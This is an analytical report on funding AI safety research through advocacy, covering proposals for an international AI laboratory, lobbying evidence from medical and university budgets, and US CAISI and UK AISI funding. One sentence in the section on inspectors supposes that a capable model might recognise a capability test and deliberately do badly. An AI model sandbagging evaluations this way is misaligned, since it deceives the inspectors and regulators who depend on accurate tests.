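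The laboratory would also need researchers, many of whom already work for AI companies. Moving them could make AI less safe if they do their best work next to the teams that build the models. Suppose a laboratory hires 300 safety researchers, 200 of whom would otherwise have done similar work at a company. The field gains only the work of the other 100, unless the laboratory's equipment and access make the 200 more productive. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, so that company researchers could advise the laboratory without leaving their jobs. Hosting researchers temporarily, as CERN does, would help for the same reason.

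Public employers can struggle to hire. The Centre for Future Generations notes that EuroHPC had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive that fell short of its target, and that the EU's AI Office had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser. The think tank wants the laboratory to be free to pay competitive salaries and to have a famous founding leader who would attract others. If a government insisted on civil service pay, the laboratory would probably have too few experts to use its facilities.

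### Another AI developer

A laboratory with chips worth tens of billions of euros may start building frontier models itself. The European blueprint includes this as a goal, stating that the laboratory should one day be able to "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities".

If an international laboratory fails to catch up with the AI companies, much of the money will have little effect on safety. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* lists national models from Sweden, Singapore and Spain as examples of publicly funded AI that people do not use, and blames bureaucracy, a lack of product skills and competition from more agile companies. Some critics expect a new European laboratory to remain two or three generations behind. If an international laboratory does catch up, the companies will have another competitor to race against.

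The Centre for Future Generations expected progress to depend less on computing power, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with fewer resources. It also wanted safety thresholds that would trigger stricter controls as models improved. The laboratory would release ordinary models openly, license riskier ones to approved companies and keep the most dangerous ones on its own servers. These rules might make it a more careful developer than its rivals, but it would still put pressure on them. Since then, one co-author of a CERN for AI proposal has moved away from the idea of a publicly funded laboratory that competes directly at the frontier.

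With a quality discount of 0.125, the benefit would disappear if each euro spent outside foundational research did only a sixth as much harm as a well-spent safety euro does good. A donor who believes that racing is the main danger should therefore oppose this version of the laboratory, even though a quarter of its budget would go to research the donor might like.

Brundage's design avoids adding a competitor by combining existing ones, but it is much harder to bring about, since rival companies and governments would have to share their most valuable secrets. The AI Safety Project avoids adding a competitor by not building frontier models, provided that its charter prevents it from building them later.

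### Inspectors instead of researchers

Other critics think research is the wrong thing to fund. In their view, AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and a laboratory can't make a company use its findings. They want governments to agree first on *red lines*, limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

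The critics point out that this idea already has support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and in 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies each called for some form of international oversight. The critics also worry that a campaign for a laboratory gives politicians something pleasant to announce while companies carry on as before. What happened to the CERN name in Brussels is good evidence for this worry.

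The claim that agreement should come before institutions has mixed historical support. The EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and governments strengthened the ozone treaties after signing them. But the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a technical body can exist before the rules it later helps to enforce.

An inspection body might not be quicker to create, either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes rewarding participants with access to advanced AI chips, and accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades. Ho and colleagues note that inspectors could find large training projects by watching data centres, but that governments are less likely to agree to more intrusive checks. Negotiators never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons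 Convention.

Inspectors would also need research to develop reliable tests. Enforcing a ban on AI models that can help make biological weapons requires a test for that ability, and a capable model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Enforcement also makes safety research more valuable. In the earlier model of a company that offsets safety work by taking more risk, extra safety work helped only when a law limited what the company could build.

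The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a laboratory that would build its own models, and weakest against one that would develop tests and verification tools for a future inspection body. It does show that leverage is an incomplete measure of what advocacy can achieve, because budget advocates would count a treaty that stopped a dangerous training run as a failure if it moved almost no public research money.

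### What a donor could buy

A donor with $2 million cannot pay for a laboratory, or even for much of a small institute. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a centre where about 14 resident scholars would study how companies and governments behave rather than work on models. It would cost $12 million a year, so $2 million would run it for two months.

The same money goes much further on planning. Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Plans are fairly cheap. Five authors produced the European blueprint after five months of research. Even if they had all worked on it full time at $150,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $310,000. A law firm or advocacy group could then check whether the plan is legal, as The Good Lobby did for the blueprint.

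None of these three designs has a published budget for a laboratory that would do only safety research. Companies would still need a standard contract that sets out who may examine their models and what happens if something leaks. They may also need permission under competition law to share safety information. Brundage leaves open who would profit from the project's inventions. A donor could fund work on any of these gaps without first choosing between a laboratory and an inspection body, because both would need secure access to models.

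Some planning has already been done. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy wrote a paper for a Canadian think tank, summarised by PYMNTS, on how to design a joint international AI laboratory. They assume that governments have become willing to cooperate much more closely. That may be the right assumption for planning, because a serious accident could make governments want a laboratory within weeks, and they would probably choose from the designs that already existed.

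The expected return is very large on paper. By the earlier formula, a $2 million plan for the €30 billion European laboratory would match direct grants if it raised the chance of success by about 0.05 percentage points, even with the discount of 0.125. But nobody can distinguish a rise that small from none, and the calculation leaves out both the delay and the possible harm from adding another developer. The low threshold is a reason to fund a modest plan and see who takes it up, but a poor reason to commit the whole $2 million.

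The donor should decide in advance what would count as success. CAIRNE did well by the usual measures of advocacy, since the head of the Commission adopted its slogan, but its leaders say they did not get the laboratory. Better early signs would be a government paying for its own feasibility study, a leading company signing a conditional agreement to share its models, or a draft budget that reserves a fixed share for safety research. Eventually, researchers should be publishing safety results they could not have obtained without the laboratory. If none of the early signs appears within two years, the donor should stop paying for plans.

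## Whether advocacy changes research budgets

The best evidence on whether lobbying wins research money comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a budget of about $47 billion, and charities for particular diseases have lobbied over it for decades. Federal law has required lobbyists to disclose their spending since the mid-1990s, so economists can compare what a group spent with what its cause received.

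### Rare diseases

In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2014), the economists Hegde and Sampat followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. They measured lobbying spending using disclosures filed with the Senate. About 50 groups had spent at least $10,000 on lobbying in at least one six-month period and declared an interest in research on at least one of the diseases. They ranged from the American Cancer Society to the Charcot-Marie-Tooth Association, which represents people with an inherited nerve disorder.

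These groups won report language about particular diseases, which Hegde and Sampat call *soft earmarks*. When lobbying for a disease increased, that disease tended to get more soft earmarks the next year. In the main estimate, doubling the lobbying was associated with about 0.17 more soft earmarks per disease, or one more for every six diseases.

The NIH then responded through targeted calls, which invite proposals on a subject it has chosen. Each earmark was associated with roughly 18 percent more funding for the disease through these calls a year later. Grants for projects that researchers devised themselves, which make up more than two thirds of the NIH's grants, did not clearly change. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that doubling the lobbying for a disease raised its targeted funding by about 3 percent.

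Lobbying had no detectable effect on grants beyond its effect on earmarks. Donors can use this to test a campaign early, because a group that has lobbied through a full budget cycle without winning report language has probably won no money either.

Hegde and Sampat could not assign lobbying at random, so they had to rule out other explanations, such as a frightening disease attracting both lobbyists and research money. They compared each disease with itself in other years, removed changes that affected all diseases in the same year, and controlled for deaths, scientific publications and earlier grants. Comparing each disease with itself raised the estimated effect of lobbying on earmarks from 0.04 to 0.24, so lasting differences between diseases do not explain the result. A change that affected one disease in one year could still explain it. For example, if a senator's child fell ill, the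 charity for that disease might lobby harder and Congress might also become more sympathetic. Groups may also spend more on lobbying when they already expect to win.

The overall effect of lobbying and earmarks was about 3 to 15 percent of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Calculating how many public dollars each lobbying dollar moved would also require knowing how much the groups spent lobbying for research. *Nature*'s summary of the study says only that rare-disease advocates spend "millions of dollars" a year on lobbying, and large charities lobby about much besides research. If the NIH made $1 billion in new rare-disease grants a year and the groups spent $10 million, both invented figures, each lobbying dollar would have moved $3 to $15. At a quality discount of 0.3,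 that would be worth $0.90 to $4.50 in direct grants.

Lobbying worked best when it coincided with a scientific advance or a rise in deaths. Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbyists may have been giving Congress useful information about where research could make progress. If the same holds for AI safety, a campaign should do better after a promising interpretability result or a serious incident than in a year without either.

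### More money, or the same money moved

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money from the NIH and the Defense Department the next year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*. If a dollar of public research money is worth 30 cents of direct grants, a dollar of lobbying at that ratio would be worth $7.50 of direct grants.

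An AI safety campaign should expect less, because the costs in that ratio leave out the time of patients and their families. According to *Common Enemies* (Best, 2019), the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the March of Dimes each reported more than 2 million volunteers in the 1970s. A group without volunteers has to pay staff to do the same work.

The ratio would also overstate leverage if campaigns for one disease took money from research on another. Best thinks this seldom happened. In her view, if nobody had campaigned for breast cancer research, the NIH would have had a smaller budget, not more money for hepatitis. In *Budget Battles*, a chapter on how the campaigns affected one another, she finds that they succeeded most when the NIH's budget was growing. Medical research was then competing for money with other parts of the federal budget, and usually got it.

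That pattern has another possible explanation. An agency whose budget is growing can fund a lobby's request without cutting anyone else, so growth may have caused the campaigns' success as much as the other way around. The NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, in the middle of the period both studies cover. Hughes (2013), in *The disease olympics*, reported that advocacy becomes a zero-sum game when research budgets shrink.

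Lung and liver cancer kill many people, but even in years when research budgets grew, their funding rose more slowly than their death rates and advocacy would predict. Best connects this to stigma, since people associate these cancers with smoking and drinking.

AI safety advocates are asking for money when the NSF is already making far fewer grants, so much of the money for a new safety programme would probably come from other research.

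Public money might also displace private money, although in medicine it seems to attract it. One of several studies that Sampat reviews in *Taking Stock* found that drug companies spent more on research in areas where the NIH had spent more, though promising fields might have attracted both. Drug companies can sell the treatments that come out of public research, but AI companies have less reason to follow public money into alignment theory, which may not improve any product.

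Lobbying also changed how officials argued about budgets. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, AIDS research received far more funding than research on other diseases, so other groups began to compare diseases by "dollars per death". Almost every group could then show that its disease was underfunded, and policymakers adopted the measure because it was simple and seemed fair. AI safety advocates make a similar comparison when they cite the share of AI research spending that goes to safety. Their comparison is weaker because they cannot point to a death toll that the money would reduce.

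### Universities and their representatives

De Figueiredo and Silverman (2002) estimated the dollar return to universities from lobbying for earmarks in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*. Academic earmarks are sums that Congress writes into an appropriations bill for a project at a named university, bypassing peer review. They grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. The data cover 2,382 colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. Those that lobbied spent about $126,000 a year on average and received about $1.9 million in earmarks.

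That ratio of 15 to one is weak evidence that lobbying causes earmarks, because a university that expects an earmark has more reason to hire a lobbyist. De Figueiredo and Silverman therefore looked for something that would affect a university's lobbying without directly affecting its earmarks. They chose the overhead rate, the percentage that a university adds to its federal research grants to cover running costs. A high rate leaves more money for lobbying and makes an earmark worth more. Few legislators know the rate at their local college, so it probably doesn't influence their decisions directly. They also used the previous year's lobbying, which is less convincing because a university with good connections this year probably had them last year too.

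The return depended on whether the university's own senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee:

| University's representation | Average return per lobbying dollar | Return on the last dollar |
|---|---|---|
| House Appropriations Committee | $20–36 | $1.29 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | $11–17 | $1.00 |
| Neither | About zero | About zero |

The first few thousand dollars of lobbying produced most of the effect. A donor who starts the only campaign for a programme can hope for roughly the average return, but one who adds money to an existing campaign should expect a return closer to that on the last dollar. In these estimates, the return on the last dollar would not match direct grants at any discount below about 0.8.

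The estimates changed before publication. In the final version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks to universities represented on the House committee, and 3.5 percent more to those represented on the Senate committee. A column reposted as *Rent seeking in academia* (2005) gives the return on an extra dollar of lobbying as more than $4.50 with a committee member and $1.56 without. If each earmarked dollar is worth 30 cents in direct grants, those returns are worth about $1.35 and less than 50 cents.

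When states gained or lost a seat on the Senate committee, their earmarks usually rose or fell accordingly. North Carolina's senator on the committee lost his election in 1998, and earmarks to the state's universities fell by half the next year, even though the universities lobbied more. Arizona gained a seat in 1999, and its average earmark rose 41 percent with no increase in lobbying. Arkansas was an exception, as its earmarks rose after it lost its seat.

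*The Returns to Lobbying*, a later study of local governments, used house prices to separate cause from effect and found that lobbying had a smaller effect. Falling prices threatened cities' tax income and led them to lobby more. The extra lobbying did not increase their earmarks overall, though it did increase the size of earmarks for cities that won them.

A campaign for a national AI safety programme offers appropriators less for their own districts than an earmark does. Many American safety researchers work around San Francisco, so few committee members have a safety laboratory in their district. A campaign could propose research centres in appropriators' states, but the quality of the research might suffer. In the final version of the earmark study, earmarks were unrelated to a university's academic standing, and in the earlier version each top-ranked department was associated with about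 $50,000 less in earmarks.

### Mary Lasker and the growth of the NIH

The philanthropist Mary Lasker and her ally Florence Mahoney wanted national health insurance. After Congress repeatedly failed to pass it, they turned to medical research as something politicians would accept. The NIH's budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965.

It is impossible to say how much of this Lasker and Mahoney caused. Sampat lists several other influences. Wartime research had mass-produced penicillin, which made medical research look like a good investment, and the NIH took over the unfinished wartime contracts. Representative John Fogarty and Senator Lister Hill found that championing research was popular, and universities overcame their fear of federal money. Lasker and Mahoney were lobbying for something many other people also wanted. But if they deserve credit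 for only 1 percent of the 1965 budget, that is still almost $10 million.

Congress interrupted this growth in 1964 by cutting the NIH's budget, after a congressional committee had accused the agency of lax management. The NIH responded with new rules and paperwork that outlasted the cut. Lasker was unhappy with some of the research she had helped to fund, because peer reviewers preferred basic science to work on treatments. Around 1970 she and her allies tried to take the National Cancer Institute out of the NIH. Congress kept the institute in the NIH but gave it unusual budget powers. A donor whose influence ended when the appropriation passed could not have pushed for such a change afterward.

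### The Kavli Foundation and the BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to develop tools for studying the brain, grew out of a September 2011 meeting of about 25 neuroscientists and nanoscientists at a country house outside London. In the last session, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (2017), he proposed recording "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Over the next 18 months the Kavli Foundation, a science philanthropy, helped the group develop this into a proposal through almost a dozen meetings and scores of conference calls.

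The White House was looking for "grand challenges" in science. In October 2012 Tom Kalil, one of its science officials, attended the largest neuroscience conference with Miyoung Chun, the Kavli Foundation's vice-president for science, according to Nature's *Behind the scenes of a brain-mapping moon shot*. President Obama mentioned brain research in his next State of the Union address, and the BRAIN Initiative started in 2013.

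Kavli calls the proposal "a major catalyst" in *BRAIN Initiative Press Conference*. That seems fair, although the foundation is judging its own work, and an administration that wanted a grand challenge might have found another brain project. The participants disagree about whose meeting it was. Yuste credits four foundations, while Chun names three hosts and omits the Wellcome Trust.

This is a promising model for AI safety because it needs no patients and very little lobbying. Even a private foundation, which faces the strictest limits on lobbying, can pay for scientists to meet and write a proposal. The NIH's funding for the initiative came to about $2 billion in the four years below. If a $2 million effort had raised the chance of that funding by one percentage point, it would have brought in an expected $10 of research funding for every dollar spent.

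| Fiscal year | Ordinary NIH funding | Cures Act funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468M | $152M | $620M |
| 2023 | $230M | $450M | $680M |
| 2025 | $230M | $91M | $321M |
| 2026 | $234M | $195M | $429M |

The BRAIN Initiative's second source of money is the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set payments in advance for each year from fiscal 2017 to 2026. The initiative's supporters had won a ten-year schedule, but when the scheduled payment rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut the initiative's ordinary funding by $238 million, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The initiative's total funding therefore rose by only $60 million.

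Congress did not restore the ordinary funding when the scheduled payments fell. In fiscal 2025, a full-year continuing resolution held most of the NIH at its earlier level. The main exception was a $280 million cut to brain research and precision medicine, which followed the Cures Act schedule (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A continuing resolution therefore protects a programme less well when its money comes from a special fund.

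The Cures Act money has now run out. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million in ordinary funding to replace it. The initiative began with a few scientists and a foundation, and it now has more support than most new programmes could hope for. Even so, its budget will fall by 45 percent if Congress only repeats the 2026 amount.

Most medical research budgets are steadier. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, a study of 46 diseases, found that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding 11 years earlier. Once the researchers allowed for past funding, the harm a disease caused no longer predicted its budget. This suggests that a campaign will find it hard to get a programme into ordinary funding for the first time, but that the funding will probably last if it succeeds.

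### Clean energy, before and after 2025

Let's Fund raised about $1 million from roughly 2,000 donors for ITIF's clean-energy centre. The high end of its forecast for clean-energy advocacy was thousands of times the low end. In September 2020 the centre published an energy innovation plan, which John Kerry endorsed. Kerry later became President Biden's climate envoy and hired one of the centre's fellows, and another staff member joined the Energy Department. In November 2021 Congress passed an infrastructure law with about $42 billion for clean-energy research, development and demonstration.

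Let's Fund then tried to work out what its donors had achieved. One version of the calculation gave ITIF credit for an average of 5 percent of the increase in public spending, and another version gave it 0.4 percent. The lower figure is what each member would get if 250 influential people and groups shared the credit equally. Let's Fund also suggested that its donors might claim a tenth of the credit due to ITIF. These guesses produce very different returns on the $42 billion:

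| Share credited to ITIF | Public dollars per donated dollar, all of ITIF's credit | A tenth of ITIF's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 168 | 17 |
| 5% | 2,100 | 210 |

Let's Fund called these shares guesses and agreed that they were the weakest part of the calculation. More than half of the $42 billion went to demonstration projects, which are closer to building power plants than to research. The shares also don't measure what the donors' $1 million changed. The pandemic, the 2020 election and tens of thousands of climate activists had created the opportunity, and ITIF might have used it with its existing staff.

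The grant may still have been a good bet. ITIF needed to cause only 0.0024 percent of that spending to generate one public dollar per donated dollar, and a well-placed think tank could do that by improving a single clause. But people remember this grant because the opportunity came. A donor estimating the return on advocacy should also count the campaigns that were ready for an opportunity that never came.

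The opportunity for energy advocates closed in 2025, when the Energy Department committed between $1 billion and $1.6 billion to projects, down from about $20 billion a year, according to Founders Pledge's *Is U.S. Energy Innovation Advocacy Still Worth It?*. The department had plenty of money, but it had lost about 3,050 staff, and its new leaders did not want to spend on their predecessors' programmes. Officials could stop the money by not signing agreements, so advocates who had spent years winning appropriations had no vote in Congress to fight.

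Founders Pledge considered giving up on US energy advocacy but instead renewed $5.7 million in grants. It forecast that the department would commit about $10.5 billion in 2026, with an 80 percent range of about $6 billion to $17 billion. It reasoned partly that political will can recover faster than an agency can rehire. It also noted that the department had begun hiring again and that the administration liked some low-carbon technologies, including nuclear and geothermal power. Founders Pledge had some reason to be hopeful because it was judging a strategy it had backed for years, but it published a forecast that anyone can check.

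A donor can include the risk of reversal in the break-even formula. In the earlier example, a $2 million campaign seeks $20 million a year for five years, at a discount of 0.3. If the programme has a 15 percent chance of ending after each year, it lasts 3.7 years on average, and the break-even probability rises from 6.7 to 9 percentage points. At a 30 percent chance, it lasts 2.8 years and the break-even probability is 12 points. Reversal alone therefore weakens the case for advocacy less than a poor quality discount would. However, a political change that ends one programme is likely to end several at once, so a donor who funds five campaigns in the same country is less diversified than it appears.

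### A cause without patients

In 2026 the NIH received a 0.9 percent increase after the president proposed a 40 percent cut, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills*. Patients are part of the reason. Cook-Deegan (2023) writes that "everyone is against disease and for health" and describes the NIH's support as broad, bipartisan and passionate.

AI safety has no comparable group of victims to lobby for its research. Its worst dangers lie in the future, and people already harmed by AI, such as those who have lost money to AI-assisted fraud, have little reason to ask for interpretability research. Even medical researchers have had trouble when voters could not connect a subject with an illness. Sampat retells a story in which a congressman asked about the NIH's microbiology institute, "Whoever died of microbiology?" In 1955 Congress renamed it the National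 Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, expecting the new name to attract more money. An AI safety topic such as "scalable oversight" would probably be even harder to fund than microbiology was.

Several rare-disease groups won report language despite representing very few people, which is somewhat encouraging for AI safety groups. But even a small charity can bring a sick child's parents to a senator's office, while an AI safety group would have to send a scientist. That worked for the brain researchers when the White House was looking for ideas, but it is less likely to work on an appropriator choosing among thousands of requests.

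AI safety shares some of the features that Best thinks helped disease campaigns. Those campaigns asked for things that almost nobody opposed, usually research and public awareness, and avoided fights with companies. Research money is likewise one of the least controversial things an AI safety group can request. Groups that also lobby for strict rules on AI companies may lose some of this advantage, so a donor might prefer to fund a separate organisation that asks only for research.

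Universities could do some of the lobbying that patients do for medical research, since the NSF's budget survived without patients to defend it. Advocates could start with the 129 institutions in the AI Forge forum. The first appropriation will be the hardest to win, because universities will have more reason to lobby for safety research once it pays some of their salaries.

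## What campaigns for safety institute budgets have won

The US and UK already fund AI safety bodies through their ordinary budgets. US spending bills have included a separate sum for CAISI since fiscal 2024, and UK AISI has received public money since 2023. Both governments publish these budgets, and advocates publish some of their letters asking for more, so a donor can compare the requests with the results.

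### CAISI's first three years

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its founding budget was therefore also $10 million, and inflation has slightly reduced its value since.

The 2026 money is part of a larger sum for AI at NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that accompanied the spending law. Congress wanted NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" through CAISI. Because the CAISI figure is only a maximum, NIST could have spent $3 million on CAISI and $52 million on other AI work without defying Congress, so a campaign for report language should care about the wording as much as the figure.

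The law raised NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but the increase had almost nothing to do with AI. Gates and Szakal (2026), both NIST officials, show in *NIST Budget Update* that $663 million of the extra $690 million went to one-time projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, fell from $857 million to $844 million. Advocates presented the law as a large win. MacKenzie announced the budget increase for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, and recalled that the group had led a coalition letter asking for an increase.

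AI probably did well within that smaller total. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology, and funding for the group rose from $154 million in 2025 to $203 million in 2026. Funding for NIST's core measurement work fell by $57 million over the same year. If campaigners helped AI at all, they helped it get a larger share of a shrinking laboratory budget, as one would expect from the medical studies when an agency isn't growing.

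### Why NIST reports $11 million

Gates and Szakal give CAISI's 2026 budget as $11.0 million instead of $10 million. The extra million probably came from NIST itself, because NIST reports a total AI budget of $56 million, also $1 million more than the $55 million minimum Congress required.

The president's request for 2027 has a similar discrepancy. Gates and Szakal show CAISI rising by $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million. It splits the $17 million into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $947,000 to cover rising costs in NIST's AI work. Adding only the first amount to $11.0 million gives $27 million, and adding both gives $28 million. The difference is less than a million dollars, but an advocate could easily use a discrepancy like this to claim a 10 percent increase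 in CAISI's budget that nobody voted for.

### The bills for 2027

Whichever total is right, the president asked Congress to multiply CAISI's budget by about two and a half. The request would expand only NIST's AI programme, adding 34 posts to the existing 93. The administration wanted to cut the other laboratory programmes by $145 million, including $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy and $20 million from biotechnology. A donor who worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered viruses might regret some of those cuts, but most were unrelated to CAISI, since the AI increase would use only $16 million of the savings.

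The earlier advice to seek new money from Congress rather than the administration therefore fails for CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) approved "up to $15,000,000", which is less than a third of the increase the president wanted. It also told NIST to spend part of this on grants for securing AI chips and verifying where they are. If those grants took $5 million, the rest of CAISI would have the same $10 million as before.

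CAISI also competed with many other projects for money in the House committee's report. The committee offered up to $8 million to train emergency workers to fly drones, up to $6 million for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA, and $275 million for local research projects. It left NIST's laboratory programmes with $725 million, 14 percent less than in 2026, so a larger budget for CAISI would again mean less money for other NIST programmes.

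The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, was published in mid-November. It allots $1.1 billion to NIST and lists AI among the fields NIST should support, but gives no separate figure for CAISI. The House allotted NIST more, $1.3 billion, but that total included the local projects. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate draft slightly increases NSF funding, while the House bill cuts it by 20 percent.

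In early December the two chambers had still not agreed on a final bill, and another continuing resolution would normally keep CAISI's funding at its 2026 rate. Negotiators also have much larger requests to consider. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the administration asked in November for $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. The difference between $15 million and $28 million is so small that negotiators could settle it in a single conversation or forget about it.

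### Why $100 million a year would not be money

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, the largest figure in the debate, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman favoured a higher figure than the bill's $20 million, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

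Obernolte has also drafted a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would establish CAISI by statute and give it a long list of duties. Putting $100 million a year into that draft, or into the committee's bill, would only authorize the spending. The appropriations subcommittee would still have to find the money every year within a total that also pays for the NSF, NASA and the FBI, and it could legally provide $15 million instead.

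An authorization would at least make CAISI harder to abolish. But the committee's $20 million is less than the $28 million the president has already requested, so an appropriator who didn't want to fund the full request could cite the lower figure.

A larger CAISI would spend only part of its money on safety research. The draft Act covers interpretability, resistance to attack and dangerous capabilities, but it also directs CAISI to track foreign competitors' AI, work on labelling AI-generated content, help other federal agencies test their systems and hold two meetings a year with companies and officials. Many of these services are useful, but a safety donor would not have paid for all of them. Obernolte also proposed removing the committee bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. With such a tight cap, CAISI might have trouble spending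 ten times the money well.

### Britain's larger and shrinking budget

In April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The money was starting capital rather than a yearly budget. The science department's research plans, DSIT (2025), allocate the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

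The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 percent cut in cash terms. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the final year's £60 million would buy 16 percent less than the £66 million did. Over the same years, DSIT is increasing UK Research and Innovation's budget by 13 percent in cash terms and more than doubling the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's. DSIT describes UK AISI's money as enough "to maintain current operations", so ministers chose to preserve the institute rather than expand it.

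Even so, £60 million is about $80 million, which is eight times what CAISI received in 2026 and close to the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for it. The 2024 Canadian budget gave Canada's institute C$50 million over five years, which is closer to CAISI's funding.

DSIT calls the British figures a guide and says it will move money from programmes that underspend or underperform to ones that do well, so an advocate has some chance of winning more for UK AISI before the next spending review. At the exchange rate used above, a $2 million campaign costs about £1.5 million. A campaign of that size seeking an extra £10 million a year for three years would have to raise the chance of success by 17 percentage points at a quality discount of 0.3. UK AISI employs safety researchers and has paid for outside alignment work, so a discount of 0.6 may be fairer, which would lower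 the required increase to about 8 points.

### What the coalition letters achieved

American advocates have publicly asked for more money several times. After the April 2024 letter from more than 80 organisations, Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, and CAISI stayed at $10 million. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation led another letter with about two dozen signers, and CAISI again received $10 million.

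These letters may have prevented a cut, since a new administration had little reason to protect an institute its predecessor founded. But Congress rejected deep cuts almost everywhere in the 2026 bill, which was $15 billion above the president's request, and many programmes with no AI lobby also survived.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signers asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding, including CAISI's. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the software company Workday, the Institute for Progress and the alignment research group FAR.AI. They stressed American competitiveness and the president's AI Action Plan, which was sensible in a letter to a Republican committee. They named no sum, so any increase would have met their request, and nobody can check whether the House's $15 million was more or less than they had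 hoped for.

Less than a month after the letter, the committee approved the increase. This is the best evidence that American advocates influenced CAISI's budget, but it is weak. The committee had already seen the president's request for $28 million, and staff had probably drafted much of the report before the letter arrived. Private meetings with those staff may have mattered more than the letter, but outsiders can't observe those meetings.

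The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres that advise small manufacturers, has a strong lobby. When the president asked Congress to eliminate its $175 million budget in 2027, the House committee restored all of it, citing support from both parties and both chambers. By contrast, the committee provided only about half of what the president requested for CAISI, even though he wanted to spend more on it.

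Public records don't show how much advocates have spent on CAISI so far. Groups don't have to break down their disclosed lobbying spending by issue, so one that lobbied on chip exports, state AI laws and CAISI reports a single total for all three. Even with filings from every signer, a donor could only guess how much was spent lobbying on CAISI.

The letter must have been cheap. If each of the 26 signers spent $5,000 in staff time, it cost $130,000. At a quality discount of 0.3, it would match direct grants if it raised CAISI's expected budget by about $430,000, less than a tenth of the increase that the House committee approved. An effect of that size is quite plausible, so the letter may have been an excellent use of money even though its effect is impossible to detect. But a donor with $2 million couldn't get the same return from fifteen more letters, because appropriators would learn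 little from the second one.

### Who persuaded British ministers in 2023

The British government announced its AI taskforce in March 2023, before the best-known safety warnings of that year, and the taskforce's £100 million budget on 24 April. The money was mainly meant to help Britain build and adopt safe and reliable AI models. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models appeared between the two announcements. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, did not meet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic until late May. Days later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

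The meeting and the statement cannot have secured the original funding, but they may have influenced how the government spent it. In June Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI", and he went on to recruit safety researchers. Most of the persuasion seems to have come from famous scientists, company heads and advisers with access to Downing Street. Donors had paid for some of the groundwork, since the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, relied on philanthropy.

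As with the NSF's safety programme, changing the purpose of a budget can be worth nearly as much as winning one. Suppose each pound spent by a taskforce that mainly helped British companies adopt AI would have been worth £0.05 in direct safety grants, and each pound spent by Hogarth's version was worth £0.30. Over a £100 million budget, the change was then worth £25 million in direct grants. A £1.5 million campaign would have broken even if it raised the chance of that change by 6 percentage points.

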